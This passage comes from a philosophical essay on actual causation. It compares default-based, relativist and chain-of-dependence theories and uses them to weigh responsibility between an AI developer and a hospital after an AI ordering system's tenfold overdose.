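A simpler way to keep norms out of causation is to count everything the injury depended on as a cause, and to treat the choice of which one to single out as a practical matter. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that philosophers have no good reason to call only one of them the cause. Lewis and Hall similarly hold that which causes people mention depends on the conversation.

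An advantage of this view is that two investigators who disagree completely about the hospital's duties could still write the same list of causes. But if 300 people and programs could have stopped the pump that night, the list would have at least 301 entries: the order and 300 failures to stop it, including the monitor's. The list would be true but too long for the hospital to act on, so someone would have to shorten it. That person would probably consult the hospital's procedures, the monitor's specification and what usually happens, which are the same sources that Halpern and Hitchcock use for defaults. Norms therefore enter at a later step, though on this view nobody should call the result causation.

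Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, who reject defaults, explain people's habit of singling out one cause as a bias. They compare it to a bias about probability, as Fischer (2021) describes in the dissertation *Actual Causation*. People who have just seen dramatic pictures of car accidents overestimate their chance of having one, but nobody concludes that the chance depends on the pictures. Similarly, people who blame the pen shortage on Professor Smith may be letting the department's rule interfere with a concept of causation that contains no norms.

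Fischer doubts the comparison. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken and politically engaged philosophy graduate, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and people who see that have no reason to stick to their first answer. But people can learn that the assistant taking a pen mattered as much as the professor taking one, and still have a reason to single out the professor. Fischer thinks this is because such judgements have a use, such as indicating who is responsible or what to change.

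Henne's wire experiments give Blanchard and Schaffer some support, because the norm's effect faded once participants saw all the alternatives, as a correctable bias would. But nobody was responsible for anything in those pictures, so the experiments may be weak evidence about cases where someone has broken a rule.

### Causation relative to a set of possibilities

Even the list of 301 causes depends on what the modeller treats as possible. McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that this is true of every causal model. A model is accurate if everything it implies about a situation is true, but whether that holds depends on a set of background possibilities, which McDonald calls a "modal profile".

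One of McDonald's examples has two lamps and one switch. The first lamp is on when the switch is up, and the second is on when it is down. There is only enough copper wire to complete one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so a modeller has to represent them with two values of one variable. If we allow that there could have been more wire, both lamps could have been on, and the modeller needs two variables, even though the actual lamps and wire are the same.

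The equations in a causal model also depend on what we hold fixed. Suppose a pigeon called Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. If we hold the factory's products fixed, she would have pecked at a red chip, because any red chip in the yard is scarlet. If the chip could have been any colour, a red chip might have been another shade of red, and she might not have pecked.

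The dosing model can have the same problem. Suppose someone defines A = 0 as any order except a tenfold one. If the faulty unit conversion can only multiply by ten, the only alternative to the overdose is the correct dose, and D = A × (1 − M) is right. If the system could also have ordered nine times the dose, the patient might have been injured even when A = 0, and the equation is wrong. An engineer testing the equation would first have to decide which doses to try, so the facts determine the equations only after someone has specified what could have varied.

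This matters because, under most theories, one thing causes another if it does so in at least one suitable model. In another of McDonald's examples, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only while the biscuits are out, and the tearoom is too far away for him to visit both in time. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, he could either eat biscuits or water the plant. A model with those two options is accurate, and in it, eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt. In a similar model, not watering the plant gave him a stomach ache. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald adds that the problem affects any theory that reduces causation to dependence, whether or not it uses causal models.

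McDonald gives two reasons why a single model that includes every possibility would not avoid this. The first relies on an example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, a gas cylinder with a plunger. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When it is free, the weight on top determines the pressure, the pressure and temperature determine the volume, and the volume determines the plunger's position. Unlocking the plunger reverses some of the equations, so no single model can represent both conditions.

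The other reason is that such a model would make almost everything a direct cause of almost everything that happens later. It is consistent with physics that a car parked near Seattle in 1932 could have gone through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to stop the COVID-19 pandemic. If that possibility counts, the fact that the car was parked was a direct cause of the pandemic.

Admitting only serious possibilities instead would bring back the difficulties with defaults because, as McDonald points out, people judge seriousness by what is likely or normal. Even likelihood depends on which cases we count. If the monitor catches 95% of all overdoses but only 20% of overdoses of this drug, it is unclear whether a block was likely on the night of the injury.

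McDonald therefore concludes that one event causes another only relative to a set of possibilities, so a causal claim that leaves them out is incomplete. On this view, the Prince's eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout, but not given that he could have both eaten the biscuits and watered the plant.

The same can happen in the hospital. Suppose the monitor's computer can do only one job at a time, and it was backing up patient records when the overdose order arrived. It had no other jobs to run, so the alternative to the backup was to screen the order, and the backup therefore caused the injury. If the computer could have done both at once, the backup would have been irrelevant, and the failure to screen the order would have caused the injury.

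### Whether relative answers are objective

McDonald distinguishes objectivity from realism about causation, which people often conflate. A question is objective, in McDonald's sense, if it has one determinate answer. Realism about causation is the view that what causes what doesn't depend on our minds or language. Causal relativism is a realist view on which causal questions aren't objective in this sense. We can choose which possibilities to consider, but what causes what, given that choice, isn't up to us.

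Causation may be relative in the way that speed is. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Neither speed is a matter of opinion, but "how fast is she moving?" has no single answer until someone says relative to what. If causation is like this, it is about as objective as most people could want.

But physicists can convert one speed into the other, and it rarely matters which they report. If a judge holds the computer's limit fixed, the people who scheduled the backup caused the injury, but if she doesn't, she looks to the monitor instead. On McDonald's theory, both answers are true, and she has to choose between them.

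McDonald suggests the choice is pragmatic. People seem to prefer causal claims that hold across many everyday situations, because they can use them without keeping track of unusual facts. This preference explains why nobody would blame the biscuits, since few palaces have that lock and that layout. It explains the backup case less well, because hospitals often have slow computers and could often have bought faster ones.

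### Verdicts that survive a change of model

Another response is to look for a theory that gives the same verdict in every correct model. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, shows why this is difficult. The case with a second AI system standing by can illustrate the problem if we add a variable S, which is 1 if the first system's signal reaches the pump:

S = A

B = (1 − A) × R

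D = max(S, B)

As before, A and B stand for the first and second systems' orders, and R for the second system's readiness. That night A, R, S and D were 1 and B was 0. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the first order counted as a cause because B was held at 0.

Gallow argues that a modeller can remove certain "inessential" variables without making a correct model incorrect. An outside factor such as R is inessential if, once we replace it with its actual value, every equation can still produce all the values of its left-hand variable. Replacing R with 1 gives B = 1 − A, which can still be 0 or 1, so R can go. A variable inside the model is inessential if it is just a link between two others, with no direct connection between them, and the equations still pass the same test without it. B is now such a link between A and D. Removing it leaves

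S = A

D = max(S, 1 − A)

This model is still correct, given that the second system was ready. But if we set A to 0, D is 1 whatever S is, so the first order no longer counts as a cause under the modified definition or the 2005 version. The verdict changed because a modeller left out two variables that seemed unnecessary.

Gallow's theory avoids this by following the chain from cause to effect. The signal depends on the order, and the injury depends on the signal, since setting S to 0 while A stays at 1 gives D = max(0, 0) = 0. Both links exist in the larger and the smaller model, so the first order is a cause in both.

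A chain of dependence doesn't always establish causation. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite didn't cause the taxi to stop, even though each step depends on the one before. Gallow therefore requires the alternatives to match at each link. They don't match here, because the bite explains why Michael used his left hand rather than his right, while the taxi stopped because he hailed it rather than not.

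McDonald takes nearly the opposite approach in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, and would require modellers to include "partially mediating" variables rather than make the theory indifferent to whether B is in the model. These are roughly the variables that carry part of one variable's influence on another. B carries part of A's influence on D, so it would have to stay. The variable for whether a block signal reaches the pump on a quiet night, which stopped the idle monitor from getting credit, would also have to stay. McDonald aims to separate such cases without norms, partly because a rule about who may take pens shouldn't determine a mind-independent fact.

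Gallow still needs defaults. In one of his examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps out of the way. The boulder set off the jump that saved him, but it didn't cause him to survive, because without it he would have been in no danger. If the variables are coded suitably, this story has the same equations as the standby case, where the first order did cause the injury. Gallow tells the two cases apart by marking which values are defaults.

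He also says that a theory that uses defaults is incomplete until it gives an independent account of which values are the defaults. He leaves that task aside and works with simple networks of neurons, in which staying dormant is the default and firing is deviant. Silence is a much less obvious default for a monitor that a hospital bought to send blocks. His theory therefore limits how much the choice of variables can affect the verdict, but not how much the choice of defaults can.

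### Using defaults to locate a disagreement

Fischer accepts many of Blanchard and Schaffer's criticisms of defaults but thinks defaults are still useful when people disagree. His example is a dispute about rescue ships in the central Mediterranean, where more refugees died in 2016 than in 2015. Frontex, the European border agency, said that rescue missions near Libya had unintentionally made things worse because the prospect of rescue encouraged more people to attempt the crossing and led smugglers to use less seaworthy boats.

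Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disagreed. It attributed the rise in dangerous crossings mainly to other factors. For example, a European naval mission had been destroying smugglers' boats, and smugglers had switched to cheap rubber dinghies. It also described the charities' ships as replacing rescue missions that European states had withdrawn at the end of 2014.

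The two sides disagree about the equations because they differ on how strongly rescue ships affect the number and danger of crossings. They also disagree about what is normal. Forensic Oceanography treats rescue at sea as the default, while some of its opponents might treat the absence of rescue ships as the default.

Blanchard and Schaffer would have each side of a dispute model only the possibilities it takes seriously. Fischer objects that this hides the reason for the disagreement. If one side's model has no variable for rescue ships, we can't tell whether that side thinks the ships make no difference or that withdrawing them is unthinkable. He proposes that both sides put all the disputed variables in one model and then state their equations and defaults separately.

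He adds that judging which possibilities are serious is no clearer than judging which are normal, and does more damage. Someone with the odd idea that the Queen, not the gardener, looks after the town's flowers would leave the gardener out of the model. The model would then omit the fact that the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them. With a shared model, the odd idea affects only the defaults.

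Fischer is recommending a practice, not describing how people argue. He suspects that people who disagree about causes usually start with different models. His method doesn't resolve disagreements about norms, but it stops people from presenting them as disagreements about facts.

### The developer and the hospital

Suppose a developer sold the hospital the AI system that ordered the tenfold dose. The hospital bought the monitor elsewhere and set its alarm threshold. The developer could have built in a dose limit that rejected tenfold orders, and the hospital could have set the threshold low enough to catch them, but neither did. Let L be 1 if the AI system has the limit and T be 1 if the threshold is low enough. Given the unit conversion error, the equation is

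D = (1 − L) × (1 − T)

That night L and T were both 0, so D was 1. Setting either to 1 gives D = 0, so both omissions are but-for causes. On the view that all causes are equal, this settles the question of causation, and the two sides can disagree only about responsibility.

If we add Halpern and Hitchcock's defaults, the result depends on which values are normal:

| Default for L | Default for T | Missing dose limit | High threshold |
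|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit) | 1 (low threshold) | not a cause | cause |
| 1 (limit) | 0 (high threshold) | cause | not a cause |
| 1 (limit) | 1 (low threshold) | cause | cause |
| 0 (no limit) | 0 (high threshold) | not a cause | not a cause |

The developer will argue for the first row. It might say that few products have such a limit and that the monitor's manual tells hospitals to use a low threshold. The hospital will argue for the second row, saying that a safe product would have a limit and that most hospitals leave the threshold at the factory setting. Blanchard and Schaffer complain that defaults let a theorist "hand-write the result she wants", and both parties seem to be doing that.

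But each side uses two standards. The developer judges itself by what is common and the hospital by what the instructions require, and the hospital does the reverse. If they accepted a single standard, neither could keep its preferred row. Both omissions are causes if both sides are judged by what they should have done (the third row), and neither is if both are judged by what is common (the fourth). The patient could reasonably object to the fourth row, because it would clear everyone who had followed a common but dangerous practice.

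Defaults can remove a cause or rank it lower, but they can't make something a cause if the harm didn't depend on it. Suppose engineers replay the order with a lower threshold and the monitor still misses it. The equation is then D = 1 − L, and no choice of defaults can make the hospital's threshold a cause.

The other theories change what the two sides can claim. If we hold the AI system fixed as the developer sold it, only the threshold could have been different, and the threshold caused the injury. If we instead hold the threshold fixed, the missing limit caused it. On McDonald's view, both claims are true and they don't conflict. On Gallow's view, the developer can correctly leave L out of the model, because replacing it with 0 gives D = 1 − T. Whether the threshold counts as a cause must be the same in this smaller model as in the larger one. But the smaller model leaves out the dose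 limit, so the developer can't use it to show that the missing limit wasn't a cause.

The car manufacturer and its injured driver, Bob, had a similar dispute about what the car could have done. Fischer's method would have each pair put every disputed option in one model. The developer and the hospital could then sort their disagreements by what might settle them:

| Disagreement | What could settle it |
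|---|---|
| Would the dose limit have rejected this order? | an experiment on a copy of the system |
| Would a lower threshold have caught it? | an experiment on the monitor |
| How often does the system order tenfold doses? | repeated tests, once both sides agree which drugs and patients to count |
| Who had to check the threshold? | the contract |
| Did the system have to include a dose limit? | regulation, or the contract if it covers this |
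| Should the model hold the system fixed as sold? | neither an experiment nor, usually, a contract |
| Does a failure to prevent an injury cause it in the same sense as an order does? | neither |

A contract plays a different role in each theory. For Halpern and Hitchcock, a clause that makes the hospital responsible for the threshold can supply a default, so it can affect what caused the injury. For Lewis, the clause affects only which cause people have reason to mention. For McDonald, it gives at most a reason to consider one set of possibilities instead of another. A court could enforce the clause without deciding which theory is correct.

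### Choosing defaults before the accident

The developer and the hospital can more easily choose favourable defaults after an injury, when each knows which ones would clear it of blame. Fixing the defaults in advance makes this harder, as with Audita's list of duties and the contract that sets a "safe default" for AI agents. A company that sells both ordering systems and monitors doesn't know beforehand which will fail first, so if it writes a lenient rule for ordering systems and a strict one for monitors, it may later have to defend a monitor under the strict rule.

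Fixing duties in advance gives less protection when the company sells only one kind of product. A developer of ordering systems can put "the customer is responsible for checking all orders" in every contract, and a small hospital may have to accept it. This clause favours the developer as much as any it could have written afterwards. A regulator can avoid this by setting the same duties for every developer and hospital, as long as the developers don't also write the regulation.

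Rules made in advance also leave gaps. The contract may specify who sets the threshold but not who checks it after a software update changes the format of the orders. Someone then has to extend the old rule to an unforeseen case, and by then each side knows which extension would help it. A contract could reduce the problem by naming an outside expert to fill gaps, or by stating a general standard, such as what a competent hospital pharmacist would have checked.

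The developer and the hospital can agree by contract that an unchecked threshold is the hospital's failure, and that may be a sensible way to divide the cost of the patient's injury. But the patient didn't sign the contract, so it gives him no reason to accept that the missing dose limit didn't cause his injury.
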